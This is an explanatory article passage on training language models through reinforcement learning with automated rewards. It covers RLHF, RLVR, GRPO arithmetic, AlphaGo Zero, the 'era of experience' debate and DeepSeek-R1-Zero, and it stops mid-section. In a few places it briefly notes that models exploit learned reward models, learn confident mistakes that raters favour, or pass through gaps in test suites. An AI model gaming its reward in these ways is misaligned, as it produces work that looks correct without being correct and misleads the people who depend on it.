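# Training AI models on their own experience and automated rewards instead of human-labelled data

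## How learning from human labels differs from learning from experience

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make those probabilities more useful. For most language models, the training material has come from people: text they wrote, example answers they composed, and ratings they gave. Training on experience and automated rewards replaces part of this human material. The model attempts a task, something other than a human rater scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

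Trial-and-error learning is older than language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to Atari games and Go, where programs found new strategies by playing and surpassed human players. With language models, trial and error usually starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Almost every current system therefore learns from both human data and experience, and working out how much of its training depends on people requires examining each stage.

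### Who supplies what at each stage

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it. The result is called a base model, and it has a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions, asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then drifted into executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and the numbering of calendar years.

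Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction task but changes the data. The model is trained on instructions paired with good responses, and it is scored only on how well it predicts the responses. The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI took prompts that hired labellers had written or that users had sent to its models, and had labellers write the desired answers. Lambert puts this stage at roughly 10,000 examples.

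The term "human-labelled" is now used more loosely. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples, and most of the answers came from other models such as GPT-4o. Those models had themselves learned from people, so the human contribution is indirect. Either way, the trained model copies a fixed answer that came from outside.

RLHF lets the model write its own answers. People compare pairs of them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual version gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

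$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a model that chases its score too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started.

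RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. In Lambert's example, the model is asked to add up all the primes below 20. It can use any reasoning but must put its final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code extract that answer and compare it with the correct sum, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a Fibonacci function, the program runs the model's code and checks, among other things, that the tenth value is 55. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

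| Stage | Who sets the tasks | Who gives the answers | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No one; any text will do | The text itself, mostly human-written | Match with the actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People, or models prompted by people | People, or a stronger model | Match with the given answer |
| RLHF | People | The model in training | A reward model fitted to people's preferences |
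| RLVR | Mostly people, who also write the answer keys and tests | The model in training | A program |

The table shows two separate changes. From supervised fine-tuning to RLHF, the model starts producing the answers. From RLHF to RLVR, automation replaces most of the human judgement, though a person still had to write 77 in the answer key. RLHF is therefore already learning by trial and error, but its reward is a prediction of someone's opinion. A test suite that runs the code gives a grounded reward, which measures the attempt's actual result.

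Experience in the full sense requires more than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their actions. A maths problem provides only a limited form of this, since the model gets one prompt, gives one answer and receives one bit of feedback, and nothing it writes changes what it will face next. Training in which the model runs code, calls tools or browses the web comes closer, because each action changes what the model sees next.

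RLVR began as a small final step in training. Tülu 3, the project that coined the term, used about 10,000 prompts for it. In DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, RLVR took about 147,000 GPU-hours of computing, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model. Lambert reports that this share has kept growing since.

### The two objectives, and a toy case

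Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to task $x$. Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset $D$ of tasks with given answers $y^*$ and minimises the negative log-likelihood of those answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*) \sim D}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward over answers that the model itself produces:

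$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The important difference is where $y$ comes from. In the first formula, $y$ is fixed in the dataset. In the second, the model samples $y$, so the data changes as the model changes, and the model gets feedback on its own mistakes instead of training only on someone else's good work.

Take a kind of problem with two methods, one right and one wrong, and a demonstrator who uses the right one 60% of the time. Let $q$ be the model's probability of choosing the right method. Trained on a large number of demonstrations, the model minimises

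$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1 - q)$$

and the minimum is at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.67. Suppose the model somehow got better and used the right method 90% of the time. Its loss would *rise* to 0.98. Measured as an imitator it has become worse, because the demonstrator's errors are part of what it is supposed to reproduce. Now give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward is just $q$, which goes up all the way to $q = 1$. No one has shown the model a better demonstrator; all that has changed is the target.

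The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty and the starting rate is 60%, the best trade-off is

$$q^* = \frac{0.6\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.6\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.4}$$

which comes to about 80% for $\beta = 1$, 92% for $\beta = 0.5$, and as good as 100% for the much smaller weights common in practice. For GRPO, the algorithm described below, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contains a proof of the general point. Under mild assumptions, repeated training with 0/1 rewards settles at a success rate above the starting model's. The proof does not promise 100%.

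The toy case overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the 60% limit applies to the model's full distribution of answers, and a user who always took the model's most probable method would get the right one every time. (With a demonstrator at 40%, that user would get the wrong one every time.) Second, anyone who could identify the failed demonstrations could remove them and train the model to imitate the rest, which also leads to 100%. The model therefore surpasses the demonstrator because of the information about which attempts worked. Reinforcement learning is one way to use that information, which is easy to collect from the model's own attempts.

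### GRPO, with numbers

Several algorithms can maximise the second objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is used throughout the work on verifiable rewards. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. GRPO replaces that network by having the model attempt the same question several times and comparing the attempts.

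For one question, the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single batch can change any one token's probability. The original version also includes the penalty for drifting from a reference model, though Lambert notes that many later reasoning models were trained without it.

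Say that 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, which is about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. Two pushes of +1.73 balance six of −0.58, so the group as a whole sums to zero. The numbers change with the success rate like this:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
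|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success among failures gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure among successes gets a negative advantage of the same size. In the top and bottom rows, where the model always or never solves the question, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The standard deviation is also zero in these rows, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

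If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 8 attempts will contain at least one success only about 8% of the time, and the other 92% of the computation on that question is wasted. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, the chance is about 47%. At a 20% success rate, a group of 8 contains both successes and failures 83% of the time. Many developers therefore test their problem set before training, for example with 16 attempts at each problem, and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

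GRPO is crude in other ways. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if an answer contains a mistake but ends up correct, the mistake is rewarded too. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. With it, a lone success in a group of 8 counts 1.75 times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times in standard GRPO. It isn't clear which is better, since a lone success on a hard question may be the most valuable rollout in the batch.

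DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. GRPO training on about 144,000 questions from the fine-tuning data raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward still came from a learned model, which was trained on judgements of whether answers were correct.

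*DeepSeekMath* reports a more telling experiment, which compared several ways of training a smaller model on the same kind of signal. The simplest was the filtering trick from the toy case: sample answers from the starting model once, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Sampling fresh answers from the model as it improved worked about as well early on and clearly better later, when the model had changed so much that the old samples no longer resembled its current answers. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better again, and scoring each step of the reasoning instead of only the end helped further. The source of the answers therefore matters in practice as well as in the formula, and imitating only correct answers leaves out useful information from the wrong ones.

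### Where an automated reward can come from

The most common source of reward is a program that checks the result, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a script that compares answers with a key. It costs little per attempt and scores the same answer the same way every time, but someone has to be able to write the check, and a test suite with a gap can pass wrong code.

A model can also learn by competing. In a game such as Go, the rules determine who won, and if the opponent is a copy of the learner, it gets stronger as the learner does. Task-setting self-play applies this idea to language models by having a proposer invent tasks and a solver attempt them. In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles and a Python interpreter checks the work.

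The model can also score its own answers. This works for tasks that have no checker, such as judging an essay, though the score comes from the same parameters that produced the answer.

### Four ceilings

"Getting past human data" can mean overcoming any of four limits, and much of the disagreement in this field arises because people mean different limits.

As the toy case showed, a model that imitates demonstrations perfectly ends up with the same mix of good and bad work as its sources. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Absolute Zero* that the usual way around this limit, copying a stronger model instead of people, is unavailable to developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy. RLHF and RLVR both avoid the limit because neither trains the model to reproduce a given answer.

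RLHF is limited by the judgement of raters. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so this limit is usually higher than the limit of learning from human-written answers. But the reward model learns only what raters prefer. If an answer is better in a way that raters can't see, it gets no more reward than one that merely looks as good, and if raters reliably prefer a confident mistake, the model learns to make confident mistakes. An automated test that runs the model's code avoids this problem for the behaviour it checks.

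RLVR also needs a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, more of the existing problems move into the bottom row of the table above, and it learns nothing from them. Zhao and colleagues stress that under RLVR human experts still choose the questions and write the answer keys. They doubt that this will scale, and they suggest that a system beyond human intelligence might have little to learn from tasks that people set. But people can set some tasks that they can't solve themselves. A mathematician can state a conjecture that nobody knows how to prove, and a proof checker can still verify a proof of it. If the answer key has to contain the answer, though, someone must have solved the problem already.

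The last ceiling comes from the base model, not from labels. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does occasionally, so the base model must sometimes succeed on its own. With a starting rate of 0 in place of 0.6 (and 1 in place of 0.4), the toy formula returns 0 for any $\beta$. A rate of one in a million is hardly better, because 64 rollouts would almost never include a success. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR stays within this limit. In their tests, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given many attempts at each (measured by pass@k). They contrast this with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one and can learn reasoning it didn't have. Other researchers dispute this interpretation, partly because they disagree about whether many small shifts can make a practically unreachable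 solution reachable.

A system can exceed one of these limits but not another. The model in the toy case went from 60% to nearly 100%, well past its demonstrator, by using a method the demonstrator had shown it. We could correctly say that the model had reached superhuman reliability and also that it had learned nothing new.

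## The case for replacing human data with experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known argument for replacing human data with experience. Silver helped lead the research behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for founding modern reinforcement learning.

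Proponents of learning from experience acknowledge that training on human text produced models that can write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, a far wider range of tasks than earlier reinforcement learning systems could handle. But they argue that imitation on its own probably can't produce superhuman ability in many of the most important fields.

Part of Silver and Sutton's case is that a strong model gains little from material worse than its own work, and that developers have already used most of the better material or soon will, especially in mathematics, coding and science. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements, so this is the least supported step in the essay.

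Existing text also can't contain what nobody has discovered. This matters more in fields that depend on experiments than in mathematics. A new theorem follows from axioms already in print, so a system could in principle reach it by reasoning alone. But to find out the strength of a new alloy or the side effects of a new drug, someone has to make the alloy or drug and test it.

An expert who reads a proposed experiment and calls it promising does so before anyone has run it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a model's performance, because raters won't reward a strategy they don't appreciate.

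What they want is data that gets better as the learner does. A fixed method of generating synthetic data fails this test, since a good enough learner soon outgrows it. An agent's own experience passes, because a stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reached. (They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more.)

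### What Silver and Sutton propose

Silver and Sutton first propose that agents should learn from long streams of experience. A chat assistant typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Training on separate maths problems is similarly split into unconnected episodes. They imagine a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and exercise for months, or a language tutor that adapts over years. Such an agent could take a step that looks useless or even harmful at first because it helps much later.

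They also want agents to act in the world instead of mainly exchanging text with users. Models already do some of this when they run code, call other software and operate computers through the same screens people use. Silver and Sutton would extend it to monitoring sensors, pointing telescopes and controlling robotic arms in laboratories.

Under this proposal, rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A tutor could use exam results, and an agent designing materials could use measured or simulated tensile strength. People could still supply rewards, provided they judge the outcome. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tastes good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging it. Human feedback could also adjust which measurements count.

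Silver and Sutton's last proposal is to let agents develop their own methods of reasoning. Current models reason in human language, partly because they learned from human reasoning, but Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation. They would also give each agent a world model, which learns to predict what each action will lead to, so that the agent can plan by comparing the predicted consequences.

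Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system that only absorbs what people currently think becomes an echo chamber for those views. In their thought experiment, a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one trained 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got from each stage to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

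The example is a good argument for testing ideas against the world, but a much weaker one for doing without inherited ideas. The physicists who developed quantum mechanics had first learned Newtonian mechanics, which helped them see which measurements were strange. On this reading, the example supports adding experience to human knowledge, as AlphaProof did.

### AlphaGo Zero

The main evidence that a system can learn without any human examples predates the essay by eight years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

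Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability $p$ for each possible move, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, and at each position $s$ in a simulation it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is how well the move has done in the simulations so far, $P$ is the network's initial probability for it, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high $P$ early. If a move keeps leading to bad positions, its $Q$ falls and the search shifts to other moves.

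Say the network gives move A 50% and move B 10%, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and spends 1,000 simulations on B and 400 on A. Training then pushes the network towards 62.5% for B and 25% for A, the shares of the 1,600 simulations. At the same time it pushes $v$ towards the game's actual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The full loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

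where $\pi$ is the search's distribution over moves and the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is the same kind of imitation loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. AlphaGo Zero does imitate a better player, but the better player is itself with time to think. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets again, and the real result of each game corrects the network when its estimates of who is winning are wrong.

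The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, about 19 per second. After 36 hours the program was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and won 89–11. Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament with five seconds per move, rating each program on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

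| Program | Human games used in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | None | 3,055 |

The bottom row shows how much the program depends on looking ahead. Without search, the same network drops by more than 2,000 points.

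A large part of the gap between AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaGo Lee's scores comes from Zero's better network design, so the gap doesn't measure the harm done by human data, though people often read it that way. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on one fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared Zero's network design and learning algorithm, though it kept some hand-written Go features and an older way of evaluating positions. The results show that human games were unnecessary, but it is harder to tell whether they held Master back.

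A cleaner test used a network of identical design trained on human games from KGS, an online Go server. The loss was the same, except that it put less weight on predicting the winner, and the network learned to predict the human's move instead of the search's distribution over moves. On professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player became stronger than the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

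This illustrates the problem with prejudgement. Someone who ranked the two networks by how often they agreed with professionals would have picked the weaker player. It doesn't follow that stronger play always means less human-like play, since the larger 40-day network agreed with professionals slightly more often than the 3-day one, at 51.3%. And the human-trained network had a modest teacher, because the KGS games came from amateurs. (Silver and colleagues write that it was better at predicting who won professional games, but their own table of errors has the self-taught network ahead there too, 0.177 against 0.207, where lower is better.)

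The way AlphaGo Zero learned also suggests that it probably learned Go differently from people, not just faster. It found several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variants that were new to them. It was also surprisingly late to understand ladders, long capture sequences that human players learn near the beginning.

### How the view has hardened

In 2025, Silver and Sutton wanted to combine reinforcement learning with the breadth of language models. Reinforcement learning had produced new knowledge in games but remained narrow, while language models learned mostly from people. Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a good enough foundation, and they saw that year's reasoning models as a sign that the transition to learning from experience had begun.

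Fortune (2026) reported that Silver was leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London, and quoted him as wanting AI systems "to discover new things that humans don't know". In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said he expected the industry's main plan to fail. That plan is to reach superintelligence through the coding and research skills of language models. He compared human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that provides a wonderful shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

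The most radical version of the plan comes from an investor, the venture firm Sequoia. Writing for the firm in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin say the system will have "No pre-training. No imitation." and will learn everything from its own actions, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs. Silver's fossil-fuel remark would also fit a system that starts with some human data, so only Sequoia's account supports the claim of no pretraining at all. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported that the company had raised a $1.1 billion seed round and planned to build on the methods that worked in games.

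In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, the startup of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

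His technical plan predates the company. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by the Alberta AI institute Amii, outlines his design for an agent that builds a model of its world, plans with it and keeps forming new concepts. Every part of the agent keeps learning. Each parameter has its own learned step size, so the agent can revise some knowledge quickly and barely change other knowledge.

Sutton's lab is more relaxed about pretraining than Silver's company appears to be. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like. He and Sutton object to fixing the model's parameters once it is released. Sutton says that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", although in practice researchers who love the first tend to neglect the second. Javed gives the example of a person who loses the sense of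 where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A model with fixed parameters can take new information into its context, but it can't rebuild a skill in this way.

A well-known obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. If he is wrong, the Oak Lab programme is in serious trouble, because it has no frozen model to fall back on.

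### The quarrel over synthetic data

Many developers hope to replace scarce human data with data that programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". His reason is the big world hypothesis, his and Javed's term for the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. Any model of the world must therefore be a rough approximation, which an agent has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in. A simulator is a small program, so it captures only a tiny world and leaves out things such as the wear in a robot's motors or what the person across the table is thinking.

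Javed also argues that synthetic data takes human labour, because someone has to decide which data is worth having. If a developer wanted a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what the training data should look like. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts.

Sonya Huang, a Sequoia partner interviewing Javed, objected that some self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed responded by asking how many engineers that took. People build the simulator, then repeatedly find where it differs from real roads and fix it. He'd rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

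This is a good reply about cost, but it no longer supports the claim that simulation is a mistake, since simulation can evidently be worth doing with enough engineers. The point about other minds also seems too strong, because the human writing that language models train on contains a lot of evidence about what people think and want.

The objection also applies to Silver's project. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a very ambitious simulator. By Sutton's argument, such a world is too small, and its builders' knowledge limits what an agent can learn there. Silver would presumably reply that a rich enough world lets an agent go far beyond its builders, as AlphaGo Zero went beyond the people who coded the rules of Go. Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay together, still agree about what is wrong with human data, but their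 new organisations are pursuing different replacements for it.

### Go has exact rules and a clear winner

The obvious weakness of the AlphaGo Zero evidence is that Go is unusually well suited to this kind of training. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave the program: the complete rules, a way of scoring finished games, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. This is far less than a Go teacher would offer, but it provides a perfect simulator with an exact reward, which almost nobody has for a real-world problem. When the program searched 20 moves ahead, it could compute exactly the position those moves would produce.

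Self-play also ensures that a model sometimes succeeds. This matters because, under GRPO, a model that always fails at a task learns nothing from it. When a Go program plays its own equal, one of the two players wins every game, even if both choose moves at random. A randomly initialised program that tries to prove a theorem, by contrast, will fail essentially every time.

Experience can also take much longer to gather outside a game. The three-day run included 4.9 million games of Go. If a health assistant needed a day to give advice and measure the result, a single user would take more than 13,000 years to provide that many trials. A million users could supply them in five days, but only by pooling everyone's data into one shared model. Javed considers that a very inefficient way to learn, since each user wants to teach their own copy something specific.

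Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards, and they say this is why the field turned to human data. They think two things have changed. Agents can now act through ordinary software, which gives them access to many measurable outcomes, such as costs, error rates, sales and exam results. Reinforcement learning has also begun to work in open-ended reasoning, and they cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek R1 as examples.

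Both examples weaken the case for starting without human data. DeepSeek R1 began as a pretrained language model, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. Human data made these systems good enough for some attempts to succeed, and they then learned from automated rewards. The reply therefore works for the 2025 essay, but not for a company that gives up pretraining. Such a company needs another path from random behaviour to the first successes, which AlphaGo Zero never needed. That path might be a long sequence of graded tasks in a simulated world.

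AlphaGo Zero also leaves much of the essay's argument untested. It is strong evidence for grounded rewards, and its search is a fair example of reasoning that doesn't copy human thought. But each game was a short, separate episode inside a computer, so the result provides little evidence about lifelong streams of experience or action in the physical world.

### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

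Another objection, which doesn't dispute the evidence from Go, is that a model trained by imitation can surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the site Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a certain level. The researchers didn't give the models a view of the board, the rules or any information about how good the players were.

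The chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, judging by 300 games each against the program Stockfish. They played better than anyone in their training data, without rewards or self-play.

The improvement appeared only when Zhang and colleagues turned the model's temperature almost to zero. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely move. At the normal setting, a perfect imitator performs at the average of its teachers, so it can't beat the best of them. At low temperature, the model nearly always plays the move its teachers favour most as a group, as if they had voted on it.

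Imagine three players and three kinds of position, with four possible moves in each, one of them good. Each player always finds the good move in a different kind of position and guesses in the other two, so each is right (100 + 25 + 25)/3 = 50% of the time. A model that has learned from all three gives the good move a probability of 50% in every kind of position, and each bad move about 17%. It is right half the time, like the players, if it samples at the normal temperature, but every time if it always takes the most likely move.

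Real chess players' errors cancel less neatly, but the same effect seems to occur. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, and by over 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but make different blunders at crucial moments.

So a model trained by imitation can outperform its best individual demonstrator, but the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices had become too similar. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 can't be explained that way. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher rating limits. If the pattern holds elsewhere, voting helps least where the demonstrators are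 already good, which is where Silver and Sutton most want progress.

A majority vote also can't produce an answer that no one has proposed. Averaging people's explanations of the physical world 5,000 years ago would have produced a consistent belief in spirits. Zhang and colleagues state that their result gives no evidence of a model producing solutions that human experts couldn't devise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later distinguished this removal of errors from two other ways of surpassing one's sources, skill selection and skill generalization. Skill generalization could be a more serious challenge to the essay, though they studied it with simulated experts in an artificial setting.

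Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Sutton in 2025, thinks it is a mistake to set imitation against reinforcement learning, because the two are continuous and complementary. AlphaGo Master supports his view. It learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it still beat the top professionals 60–0.

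## The case for starting from human data and adding automated rewards

The leading AI laboratories pretrain a model on human text and then apply reinforcement learning, much of it with automated rewards. The main argument for this order is that a model pretrained on human text will sometimes succeed at a task, and rewarding those successes makes it succeed reliably.

### The arithmetic of a first success

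If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

The table uses groups of 16. Its last column gives the number of successes expected from a model that doesn't improve during training, over 5.3 million rollouts, the size of a DeepSeek training run described below.

| Success rate at the start | Groups of 16 with a success | Successes in 5.3 million rollouts |
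|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 530,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 53,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 5,300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 5 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 0.005 |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries learns nothing from more than 98% of its groups of attempts, but it still gets thousands of successes over the run, and each one makes the next more likely. A model that succeeds once in a billion tries would almost certainly finish the run without a single success, so it would have no signal to learn from.

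A language model with random parameters starts far below the bottom row. Putting a two-digit answer in a marked box takes about five tokens. If the model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has a 1 in $10^{25}$ chance of writing any particular sequence of that length.

A poor start also slows learning after the first success. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ controls the success rate, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The success rate then grows at

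$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

A model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 10 takes about 13 units of training time to reach 50%. Starting from 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 units, and starting from 1 in a billion takes about a billion. GRPO shortens the training time by giving extra weight to rare successes.

This arithmetic shows that the model's success rate has to be raised before reinforcement learning can work. Training on human text is one way to raise it, though a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty could in principle do the same. Human text has the advantage that it already exists and covers almost every subject.

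### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, tested how much human help a model needs after pretraining. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning (GRPO) directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model explored.

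Its reward had two equally weighted parts. One was the usual RLVR check for a correct answer or working code. The other rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags before giving the answer. No rule covered the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models at this stage because they had seen models exploit them.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult US high-school mathematics contest, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer out of 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%.

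The starting score matters as much as the final one. At a success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. On the hardest level of MATH, the model solved about 55% of the problems before training and about 90% after. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among the base model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one.

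The model's reasoning also grew longer, though it was not rewarded for length. It began using hundreds or thousands of tokens to check its work and try other approaches. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper with appendices, Guo and colleagues report that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

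Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning purely to the model's own adaptation. This is probably right for most of the run, but at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the developers contributed to the later growth by raising the limit.

### What the base model contributed

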